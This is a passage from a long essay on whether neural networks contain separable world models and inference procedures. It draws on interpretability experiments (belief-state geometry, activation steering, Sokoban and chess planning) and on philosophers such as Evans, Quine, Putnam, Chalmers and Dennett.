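However, the theorem doesn't separate the agent's model from its procedure. The 20-state environment has up to 2,000 probabilities, and with $n = 50$ the method needs about 50 choices for each. A table of those 100,000 choices would give the same estimates as a planner that calculates the choices from a stored model. A table covering every long goal would be far too big for a real agent, but that argument rests on storage limits rather than the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction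 to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that one can view even a plain policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world.

The method also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, any failure could come from either a strange goal or bad planning. Here the experimenter sets the goal and assumes that the agent is good at achieving it, which removes most of that ambiguity. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own beliefs, the same method returns those beliefs, which may be false. We can't tell from the output which assumption was right.

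An agent that achieves many goals can still fail when the environment's rules change. If two parts of the environment always change together, the probabilities $P$ can be the same whichever one influences the other, so the agent can achieve every goal without knowing the direction of influence. The direction matters if someone then controls one of the parts from outside. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must also have learned the causal relationships.

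### Where a failure lies

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small force test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language networks of mid-2025. Each prompt described a planet orbiting the sun and gave the force at 10 of 450 positions, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor. All three networks could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out the calculation.

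In other cases one can't even say which part failed. Some researchers think transformers solve regression prompts by making a series of small corrections, although Raventós and colleagues say that this needs more testing in trained networks. Suppose a network starts with a slope of $w = 0$ and makes five corrections of the form

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.2\sum_j x_j\,(y_j - w x_j).$$

With four noiseless examples at $x = 1$, each correction leaves a fifth of the error, and the final answer is off by 0.03%. With four examples at $x = 2$, each correction overshoots and makes the error 2.2 times as large, so the final error is over 50 times the true slope. One interpretation is that the network has the right model, a straight line, but an inference procedure that fails on large inputs. Another is that the procedure is sound for the inputs its model allows, but the model wrongly excludes large ones.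 The number 0.2 causes the failure under either interpretation, and the network's answers don't determine whether that number belongs to $m$ or to $i$.

Success is also ambiguous, because the training data may have covered the test cases closely enough for stored answers to work. This could explain the orbit network's score of 0.9999, since its test systems were new but came from the same simulation as the 10 million training systems.

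The regression study deals with the objection best, because Raventós and colleagues could calculate exactly how well a stored list would do on the same new tasks. They also increased the size of each task from 8 numbers to 32. The number of training tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with task size, but the threshold rose only from about 16,000 training tasks to about 65,000. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression at all these sizes, while the list estimator did increasingly worse as task size grew. The same comparison for a large language network would require counting the tasks in its training text, and they point out that it isn't clear how to sort such text into tasks.

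## Modularity and interventions inside the network

Sorting a language network's training text into tasks may be impractical, but anyone with a copy of the network can change part of it and see which answers change. If one part holds the model and another carries out the procedure, changing the first should alter the answers predictably. Philosophers of language worked out much of the logic of this test for human speakers in the 1980s.

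### A language with 100 sentences

Gareth Evans gave the standard example in 1981. A language has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald". One theory of what a speaker knows has 100 axioms, one for the meaning of each sentence. Another has 21. Ten give the person each name refers to, ten give the meaning of each predicate, and one states that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the person named.

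The two theories give every sentence the same meaning. The list of 100 is a stored-answer decomposition. In the theory with 21 axioms, the 20 axioms about words are the model, and the rule for combining them is the inference procedure.

Evans thought that facts about the speaker could still favour one theory. Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that Evans took each theory to make a claim about the states that cause the speaker's reactions. The list implies 100 such states, one per sentence. The compact theory implies 20, one per word, so the speaker uses two states for each sentence and the same state for ten different sentences. The two theories therefore make different predictions about learning and loss. Someone with 20 states who has learned "John is bald" and "Harry is happy" should understand "John is happy" without being taught it.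 If an injury destroys the state for "John", that person should stop understanding all ten sentences containing "John" at once.

Wright points out that Evans has 21 axioms but only 20 states, with no state for the combining rule. On Evans's account, a speaker who has the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly. Evans's evidence could therefore locate the model's entries in the speaker, but not the inference procedure that uses them.

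A third theory makes this gap more serious by replacing the separate combining rule with one built into each of the ten predicate axioms, so that the axiom for "bald" directly specifies which sentences containing "bald" are true. This moves the procedure into the model, yet the speaker's losses after an injury would look the same. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), the philosopher Martin Davies proposed distinguishing this theory from the one with a separate combining rule by how a speaker revises an axiom. If a reform made every sentence deny what it used to assert, a speaker with a separate rule would need to revise only that rule, while a speaker with the rule built into each predicate would need to revise all ten predicate axioms.

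Davies also had a reason not to rely on loss alone. He imagined a speaker who stores all 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. One kind of nutrient feeds the rows and another feeds the columns. If the supply to a row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John at once, as if an axiom about John had been lost. Because this failure has nothing to do with what the cells contain, Davies required a common cause that is sensitive to the stored information, so that changing the information changes all the sentences that depend on it.

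### Damaging the detector

The gas-leak detector shows what these patterns look like in a device. Suppose a fault changes a single stored number.

| Damaged number | Answers that change, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| One entry in the table | 1 |
| Weight of the first sensor, $w_1$ | 512 |
| Constant, $w_0$ | 1,024 |
| First sensor's hit rate, $p_1$ | 1,024 |
| Probability of a leak, $\pi$ | 1,024 |

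The weight $w_1$ matters only in the half of the patterns where the first sensor fires, while the hit rate $p_1$ matters in all of them, because the sensor's silence is also evidence. If $p_1$ drops from 80% to 60% in setting A, the odds of a leak fall by a quarter when the sensor fires and double when it stays silent. So an engineer who could damage one number at a time would soon know whether the box holds a table, 11 weights or 21 probabilities.

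A version of Davies's grid is easy to build. If one power line feeds every row of the table in which the first sensor fires, a break in the line removes 512 answers at once. Revision shows that the device is still a lookup table, because entering a new hit rate means rewriting the table row by row. The blog post asks why there couldn't be a nutrient story for revision too. There could be, if a controller rewrote the other rows whenever somebody corrected a few of them. But to work out the new entries, the controller would need to contain the sensor probabilities or something equivalent, and so would itself contain a compact model.

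Wright raises a different objection, that one could report the connections Evans wanted evidence of, those between the speaker's states, as a supplement to the list of 100 sentences. For the detector, the supplement would list the 512 answers that a single component affects. That is enough to describe a loss, but predicting how those answers change when the component's setting goes from one value to another requires the formula. A supplement that includes the formula is no longer just an addition to a table.

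We can't tell from damage where the model ends, though. Suppose $w_1$ gets stuck at zero in a detector that began in setting A. We could say that the model still describes the same building, but the faulty procedure always treats the first sensor as silent. We could also say that the procedure is intact, but the model now describes a building where the first sensor carries no information and leaks have a probability of 20%. Both descriptions correctly predict the damaged detector's answers to all 1,024 patterns.

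### The test for a network

In a network, the test has three steps. Find a part that seems to carry the model $m$. Change it so that it carries a different model $m'$. Then check whether the edited network computes

$$f_{\text{edited}}(x) = i(m', x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

with the same procedure $i$ as before. This is stricter than the original condition for a decomposition, because one procedure now has to fit two networks.

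The test still has a loophole. If $m$ is the network's complete program and $i$ is the instruction to run it, any edit passes, since the edited network computes whatever the edited program computes. Analysts can close the loophole by stating in advance what $m'$ means and which answers it implies, without running the edited network. They can do this for an edit that means "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but not for one described only as "weight 4,017 is now 0.3".

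Davies doubted that networks could pass a test like this. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for "coffee" everywhere, but a network's activations for the word differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". He concluded that nothing guarantees that the two phrases share an internal cause. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that requiring identical activations is too strict. Transformers represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, and that similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

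Her evidence comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues in 2022. They first corrupted a language network's activations so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" correctly, then restored them piece by piece until the right answer came back. This pointed to certain middle layers, where they calculated a small change to the weights that would make the network complete the sentence with another city. The new answer also appeared when they phrased the question differently, which is better evidence than success on the original sentence, because theychose the change to produce that success. For example, after an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the network generated text in which one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

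Budding fairly calls this evidence preliminary, but it does count against the idea that the network stores a separate answer for every sentence, because changing one such answer would leave the others alone. However, Meng and colleagues describe the layers they edited as holding keys and values, where "Eiffel Tower" is a key that retrieves the tower's properties. This is still a lookup table, with one row per landmark. A common cause in Davies's sense can therefore be a row in a table. To show that a procedure works something out from the row, one needs answers that don't simply repeat its contents, such as the route past the Brandenburg Gate.

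### Transformers that track a hidden state

Experiments on small networks can go further because the experimenter knows which model generated the data. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. One such process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. In the version used here, it stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then prints the state's own symbol 85% of the time and each of the other two symbols 7.5% of the time.

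An observer who sees only the symbols can't be certain of the state but can give each one a probability. This list of probabilities is the belief state. At the start, each state has a probability of a third. After the symbol A, the belief is 85% for state A and 7.5% for each of the others. If the next symbol is B, it becomes 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief after symbol $x$ is

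$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one particular state to another and printing $x$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of this process. Every possible belief about the process's state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in a particular state. The beliefs that actually occur form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations in the network's last layer for every input sequence. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in which those activations matched the correct beliefs,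 and the projected points reproduced the fractal.

Their controls make it unlikely that the pattern arose by chance. It emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the cases also worked on the other 80%. When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, however, accurate prediction nearly guarantees the result. If $b_A$ is the belief in state A, the probability that the next symbol is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,b_A$, and the same formula holds for B and C. The belief and the correct prediction can therefore each be computed from the other, so any network that predicts well must have information about the belief in its last layer.

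A second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. After the first bit, an observer who knows where the cycle starts expects 0 and 1 equally, whatever that bit was, but has to remember it to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs far better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network was tracking more than its next prediction. They had to combine the activations of all layers to find this, because the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol.

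### Reading a belief and changing it

Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. If someone ran a wire from an outdoor thermometer to an unused pin on the gas detector's circuit board, an analyst could read the temperature off the board perfectly, but cutting the wire wouldn't change the detector's output. Shai and colleagues read the beliefs but didn't test whether the directions they had found affected the predictions.

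Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this on the same Mess3 network. They pushed the activations from one belief towards another and compared the network's new prediction with the one that the new belief implies. They started from three points near the triangle's corners and tried 496 target beliefs spread evenly over it. They used three methods to find the directions to push in. The first was ordinary regression, which Shai and colleagues had used. The second was ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The third did not use decoding, and searched directly for directions in which a swap between two inputs has the right effect on the output.

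| How they found the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for directions that control the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the beliefs with about a fortieth of the error of ridge regression, but changing the network's activations along the directions it found barely changed the output. Those directions were almost at right angles to the ones that control the network.

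The weight that a regression gives to a direction explains why. For directions that vary independently, it is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of cases and $\lambda$ is the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose a strong direction has variance 5 and covariance 1, while a faint one has variance $10^{-8}$ and covariance $10^{-6}$. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.2 and 100. With $\lambda/n = 0.001$, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001. Ordinary regression therefore reads the belief mainly from a signal so faint that the network makes no practical use of it.

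Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best result after intervention, and measured that result on the same data. Tuning a single number allows little overfitting, so the beliefs probably control this network's predictions. The original decoding was accurate and its conclusion was largely right, but it found the wrong directions.

The same experiment gave a weaker result on a real language network, Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, which completes sentences about when a person was born. Emneby and colleagues took the component that seemed to carry one person's birth year and put it into the network's activations for another person. Without this change, the typical error was 3.7 decades, measured against the decade they were trying to insert. Ridge regression reduced the error to 2.7 decades and the direct search reduced it to 2.5, while ordinary regression left it at 3.7.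 Some of the remaining error may come from the network getting birth years wrong, since they scored it against the true ones. Still, moving a single direction transferred only part of whatever the network uses.

### A belief is not yet a model

These experiments found the network's belief, which the inference procedure calculates from the model of the process and the symbols so far. The belief changes with every symbol. The experiments did not find the model itself, which consists of the probabilities of staying, moving and printing each symbol and is the same for every sequence.

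Shai and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning the hidden structure of a process and inferring its current state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) further divides the second task into a belief about the hidden states and a map from each state to the probabilities of the next symbol. Emneby and colleagues intervene between these two steps. Their intervention shows that the later part of the network turns a belief into the right prediction, but it doesn't show how the earlier part computes that belief.

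A calculation for Mess3 shows that changing the model would have a different effect from changing the belief. All three cases below begin with the single symbol A.

| | Belief in state A | Chance that the next symbol is A |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 85% | 67% |
| Edit the belief only | 60% | 51% |
| Edit the model so that states print their own symbol 60% of the time | 60% | 42% |

The two edits produce the same belief but different predictions, and the gap between the predictions grows afterwards. The effect of an edited belief shrinks with each new symbol, while an edited model affects every later update. An experimenter who could find the 85% inside the network and lower it to 60% would have passed the test for a model.

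However, the network needs that number both to update the belief and to predict the next symbol. An engineer writing the program would store it once. Training doesn't favor a single copy, and could build the number separately into the early layers and the last layer, as it did with the two matrices in Gregor and LeCun's solver. There would then be no single part to turn down. Wright makes a related point about speakers, that the states which embody a theory needn't correspond one to one with its axioms. Failing to find a separable part is therefore poor evidence that a network has no model.

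In Mess3, the hidden state drifts, so evidence from older symbols counts for less. The probability of staying in a state determines how much less. At each step, before any new evidence arrives, a difference between the beliefs in two states shrinks to 85% of its size. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the mechanism that gathers information from earlier symbols, as moving information around the triangle of beliefs to build up the fractal. A mechanism that does this has to discount old symbols at about the right rate. If an analyst found the 85% in the attention weights, it would belong in $m$ as a fact about the process and in $i$ as the setting that controls how the network gathers evidence. Changing it to 70% would not show which label is right, because the effect would be the same under either.

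The belief geometry is also consistent with a network that looks up stored beliefs instead of computing them. There are only 9,840 sequences of up to eight symbols, the range that Emneby and colleagues used. A table giving the belief for each would contain about 20,000 numbers, and a transformer with four layers of this width usually has around 200,000 weights. The early layers could store the table, and the later ones could turn beliefs into predictions. Regression and steering would then give the same results as if the network computed the beliefs. Longer sequences would distinguish the two accounts, since the number of rows in the table triples with each extra symbol.

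Later work goes beyond depicting the beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires a proposed set of internal states to predict transitions in held-out data, and interventions on each state to have the effect specific to that state. The transition requirement comes closer to testing the model, because it concerns how the process moves as well as its current state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that exchange information, and derives each agent's belief as a component of the whole system's belief state. This gives analysts more structure to look for, but only in beliefs.

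It helps to test a large language network on an unfamiliar process that appears only in the prompt. The network can't have the right probabilities in its weights, so it must get them from the prompt. Experimenters can then vary the process while keeping the latest symbols the same, or vary the symbols while keeping the process fixed. Activations that change with the process but not with the symbols would be a much better candidate for a model than the belief state is.

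### Plans in the Sokoban agent

The same questions take a more practical form in the Sokoban agent, which learned from reward alone and plays better if it can wait before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at each square of the grid to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Drawn as arrows on the grid, these predictions show the agent's route and the path of each box.

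In specially built levels with a short route and a long one, they then altered the activations so that the arrows marked the long route, and the agent often took it. This rules out the thermometer case, in which a plan is readable but has no effect on what the agent does. But the plan is an intermediate result, like the belief state, and this test doesn't show whether the agent produced the original plan by searching, refining a rough draft or recalling a similar level.

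In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues studied how the plan forms. They found that particular groups of activations represent moves in particular directions, and that small filters extend a path square by square, forwards and backwards. When paths compete, the strength of the activations determines which survives. Their 2024 study had found no values for comparing rival plans and had tentatively favoured gradual refinement as the explanation. With the new results, the agent looks more like a program that searches from both ends, although it handles each box separately instead of representing the whole position at once.

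Taufeeque and colleagues say that the filters form a transition model, meaning a record of what each move leads to. These filters are probably the best candidate for a model in these game-playing networks. A filter that extends a path to the right encodes the fact that pushing a box to the right puts it on the next square. But the same weights also extend the path, whereas a programmer would write the rule separately from the loop that applies it.

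An experimenter could still test this by changing the rule. In a variant of Sokoban where each push slides a box two squares, the experimenter could edit only the filters for boxes. If the agent then planned correctly under the new rule, the filters would encode the rule in a form that the rest of the network can use. If it planned incorrectly, either the filters don't encode the rule or other parts of the network have their own copies of it. Altering the agent's route can't distinguish these cases because the original and altered routes both obey the normal rules.

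### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Leela Chess Zero, a chess network that answers in a single pass, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has a separate list of activations for each square of the board, so they could replace the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position and measure how much worse its choice of move became. In puzzles where the right move depends on a follow-up, the squares involved in the later move were unusually important. The researchers also found attention components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated a single line as best.

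Diogo Cruz extended this work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025). He reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does this varies a lot from position to position.

These results make it hard to claim that the network goes straight from a position to a stored move, because the later move plays a causal part in choosing the first. The network could still be recalling larger patterns, as strong human players do when they recognize a combination as a unit. If it recalled a two-move combination, activations on the second move's squares would also be important. The information passing between squares seems to fit calculation better than recall. But the interventions, like the edited plans in Sokoban, show only that an intermediate result matters. They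 changed the network's information about a square, not its representation of the rules for moving pieces, wherever those are stored.

### When any explanation can pass

All of these experiments rely on a map between the network's activations and the quantities in an explanation. For Mess3, the map is a plane. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be anything, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, one can map any network onto any algorithm for the task so that every intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts.

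Take the false claim that the detector first counts how many of its odd-numbered sensors are firing. Each of the 1,024 patterns produces its own activations, so the map can be a list that pairs every set of activations with the count that the claim requires. To "change the count to three", a tester uses the list to find activations that make the detector give the answer the claim predicts, and puts them in. The intervention succeeds every time because of how the map was built, even though the claim is false. Anderson's mimics used a translation between representations in much the same way.

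Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this with language networks that had random, untrained weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on the interventions, even though the networks couldn't do the task.

One of the assumptions is that different inputs have different activations at the layer being studied. Where that fails, even an unrestricted map can be wrong. Suppose a device reports whether exactly one of two switches is on, using one unit for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on". The claim that this layer distinguishes "only the first is on" from "only the second is on" is false under any map, because the two cases produce identical activations. In a large network, different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activations.

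In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that more than one could fit the same network. Several circuits could reproduce its behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests.

Some of this ambiguity doesn't affect the split between model and inference procedure. If a network contains two copies of the switch circuit and either is enough for the right answer, explanations that cite the first copy, the second copy or both are all correct in a way, and they all imply the same knowledge in the network. The ambiguity matters if one algorithm stores a fact in a place that the experimenter can edit and another has no such place, because the two then predict different results for the edit. A further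 intervention could decide between them, unless the map between network and algorithm is flexible enough to produce whatever result the algorithm predicts.

The natural reply to both papers is to restrict the map. A linear map of the two switches can't compute whether exactly one is on, so if an analyst can read that answer linearly from a layer's activations, the network, not the map, computed it. For the same reason, Li and colleagues count a world model as "learned" only if an equally simple function can't read it from the raw input. Restricted tests can also fail. In the Mess3 network, ordinary regression produced a linear map that read the beliefs almost perfectly but failed when Emneby and colleagues used it to change them. Testing the map on new inputs is a weaker safeguard because it detects a map that has memorised its cases but not one that has learned to perform the algorithm itself.

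A test restricted to linear maps would miss information that a network stores in a curved or scattered form, even if the network can use it perfectly well. Liu and colleagues conceded that the orbit network may store positions this way. Slightly more flexible maps would find more of these cases but also produce more false positives. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two without an assumption about how networks encode information.

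## Whether the split is a natural fact or a convention

An analyst who assumes how networks store information also assumes that there is a model inside to find. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought linguists were making a similar assumption about speakers.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two grammars of English, one based on Latin and the other more modern, that allow the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, but they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what all the boys say, but each guides only the boys who learned its rules and can state them, and neither guides native speakers.

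The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers claimed that native speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state it, so one of two grammars that fit equally well could still be wrong. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar forms a sentence by joining AB to C, and the other by joining A to BC. Asking native speakers which parts are real wouldn't help, because we don't yet know what we mean by the question and so couldn't interpret their answers. The same problem arises when we ask a language network whether it looked an answer up or worked it out.

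Quine left open whether the question has an answer, but he said that the evidence would have to come from dispositions other than accepting sentences, such as a readiness to make some inferences and not others. He also pointed out that if every rival grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could choose the simplest one that fits, and the claim about hidden rules would add nothing. For the gas-leak detector, the claim would add something, because the generative model and the weighted sum are both manageable.

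A conventionalist can use Quine's challenge to argue that the split is a convention. On this view, calling one decomposition the network's own requires a prediction that it makes and its rivals don't. Rivals have repeatedly matched such predictions through mimicry, and when two decompositions make all the same predictions, choosing between them is only a choice of notation.

The causal realist replies that a device's internal causes supply the missing evidence, as Evans and Davies argued for speakers. Suppose two devices add the numbers A, B and C. One adds A and B, stores the result, and then adds C. The other adds B and C, stores the result, and then adds A. They always give the same total, but if an engineer forces the stored result to zero, the first device returns C and the second returns A. This is observable behaviour in observable circumstances, so it seems to be the kind of evidence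 Quine wanted.

### Whether a rock can compute

The realist's reply assumes that the device stores an intermediate result regardless of who is observing it. A 1988 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam threatens this assumption. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains it with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it. For any seven minutes of the rock's existence, we can therefore label all its states in the odd minutes "A" and all those in the even minutes "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine would.

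John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* *Searle's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reconstructs him as saying that we can view anything as manipulating symbols by rules, so whether something does so depends on an observer, not physics. If that were right, there would be no fact about whether the detector contains a table or a formula, let alone where its model ends.

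Chalmers replies that passing through the right states once isn't enough to run a program. The machine must go from A to B however it got into A, and it must also have the right transitions for states it didn't enter this time. Warmer weather might have put the rock into states that aren't on Putnam's list, and the list doesn't show what would have happened next.

Chalmers then shows that this requirement is too weak. If a device keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays where we set it, we can let each possible record stand for the state that some program would have reached after those inputs. The device then counts as running every program that gives the same outputs, and all the counterfactuals hold. A device that always prints zero would count as running a program that checks whether a number is prime and then prints zero either way.

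The detector has the same problem. A version of it could write down ten readings one at a time and then look up the matching row in a table. After five readings, it has only written them down, and there are ten possible records in which three sensors fired. If we label those ten records "80% chance of a leak" and label the others in a similar way, the device counts as updating by Bayes' rule on setting A. If we label the ten records 97.7% instead, and change the other labels to match, it counts as updating on setting B.

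Chalmers answers by requiring that the program's states have parts and that each part match a separate region of the device, one that can vary independently of the others. A program that applies Bayes' rule to a stored generative model has a part for each of the 21 probabilities. No region of the table holds the first sensor's hit rate, so the device with the table doesn't run this program. A device that stores only the 11 weights doesn't run it either. Chalmers's requirement therefore distinguishes the detector's three descriptions when they are claims about what a device stores.

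It doesn't separate settings A and B, though. A device with the 11 weights can start at −13.86 and add 2.77 for each sensor that fires. In both settings, its total at every step is the log-odds of a leak if all the remaining sensors are silent. The settings therefore imply the same states and transitions, so no counterfactual about the device can support one over the other.

The reply also leaves open where the model ends. Chalmers's programs consist of states and rules for changing them. We can list the 11 weights among the states, as numbers that happen to stay the same, or write them into the rules. If the weights are adjustable, the device supports the counterfactuals of both versions.

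Relabelling also remains possible. An electronic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means true, and "or" if high means false. The same physical laws govern the voltages under either reading.

Some philosophers object to any use of counterfactuals here. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's doubt that blocking an idle connection in a system could change its conscious experience, and Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* continues the dispute. The objection matters less for models than for consciousness, because a claim about what a device's model contains is partly a claim about what the device would do with other inputs.

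### Patterns that make different mistakes

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a position between realism and conventionalism. He begins with pictures of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. He proposes that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and expects errors in 5% of cases. Both can get rich by betting on what comes next. If Jones's error rate is 25%, listing the errors in 900 dots with an efficient code takes about 730 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown. The two descriptions have the same total length if Brown's pattern takes 472 more bits to state.

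Donald Davidson compared competing interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can disagree more seriously. For example, Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. Even if one turns out to be right, the other may predict equally well over the long run, and there may be no further fact about which one described her real beliefs.

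Dennett discusses two people who agree about everything a device will do but take it for different Turing machines, because they disagree about which outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which machine it really is. This kind of disagreement can't arise between exact decompositions of a network, because none of them makes errors. But people mostly describe networks approximately, for example by saying that a chess network looks two moves ahead or that it recalls combinations. Each description might predict most of the network's moves, but different moves would count as mistakes under each.

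A realist would tell them to open the device. Dennett accepts that using physical detail gives better predictions and takes much more calculation, but he doesn't think the detail always refutes the simpler description. He made his bars in two ways. One program prints perfect bars and then adds errors. The other scatters dots around five centres, then repeatedly picks a small group of neighbouring dots and gives them all the majority colour, which sharpens the edges. We can tell the results apart because the second program more often puts an edge slightly out of place. Dennett says it can still be reasonable to call both results bars.

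The difference between the two programs matters to someone who wants to make the bars one dot wider, though it seems not to matter to someone who only wants to send the picture to a friend. The width can be changed by editing a single number in the first program, but no number sets it in the second, where it results from the spread of the dots and the voting together. When we ask what a network's model contains, we want to know which kind of program it is.

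Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test, in which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in the system. This would probably exclude Putnam's rock, because labeling its states takes a long list. But a limit on length alone wouldn't exclude the device that always prints zero, because a short program can turn the device's record of inputs into the stages of a prime test by running the whole test itself.

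### What training selected the parts for

Another proposal is to ask what each part is for. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because that is why animals with hearts survived. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two uses of "representation". In AI research and neuroscience, it often means an internal mechanism that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. Duede cites Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander for this use. In the philosophy of science, it usually means something that corresponds to its target, as a scale model corresponds to a bridge. Appealing to training history extends the first use by asking which of a part's effects explain why it is there.

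A detector's training history can show which setting its model describes, which the previous tests couldn't do. If an engineer trained the 11-number detector in a building that matches setting A, its weights result from how leaks and sensors behaved there. On this view, the detector's model is of A, and an identical detector trained in a building that matches setting B has a different model. The earlier requirement that identical networks get the same result would then be a mistake. Identical photographs of twins can be pictures of different people, so this view isn't absurd. But knowing the history wouldn't help anyone predict what either detector will do when a sensor fails.

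History is less helpful for finding the boundary between model and procedure. A standard way to train the detector is to adjust its numbers after each example:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,(y-a)\,x_j, \qquad w_0 \leftarrow w_0 + \eta\,(y-a).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if there was a leak and 0 if not, $a$ is the detector's answer, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A sensor's weight changes when $a$ differs from $y$ and that sensor fired. The formula does not reward a weight for encoding a fact or for carrying out a step. Larger networks have more complicated formulas, but end-to-end training adjusts all their weights together to improve the final answer, so it rewards each weight only for its effect on that answer.

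A defender can reply that selection often produces separate jobs without rewarding them separately. Dennett makes a related point about rules of thought, which a system may come to follow because they are good rules, without storing them anywhere. A bird's wing similarly fits the laws of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. If a network learned to answer ten kinds of question about ten buildings, and during training one group of weights changed only when the building changed and another only when the kind of question changed, that would be good evidence of a division of labour that nobody designed.

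The finished network should then show the same division. Editing the first group should change the network's answers about a building in the expected way, whatever the question. If it didn't, the log would be a poor reason to call those weights the model. Gregor and LeCun's solver shows how a part can lose its original function during training.

Kieval gives design a more modest role in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. Scientists who apply a generic network to their data have no agreed way to read its parts as features of the world. If they use knowledge of their subject to choose the architecture, they have some reason to think that what the network learns tracks real structure, though later evidence can overturn it. The hybrid pendulum system shows why this qualification is needed, because its neural component could take over from the physical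 one.

### Inference and association

The procedure would be easier to find if inference were different in kind from association, the linking of things that have occurred together. Kiefer argues in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that in general we can't tell them apart by the structure of the representations involved. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum holds that an inference happens because the thoughts have the right logical form. His account works for deduction, but the step from "it's raining" to "the streets are wet" depends on how often streets are wet when it rains, and so does a learned association.

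Mandelbaum also says that associations are equally strong in both directions. Kiefer replies that the connections between neurons needn't be. For instance, if it rains on 10 days out of 100, and streets are wet on those days and ten others, then streets are always wet when it rains, but it rains on only half the days when they are wet. A system could learn a separate link for each direction, each with its own strength.

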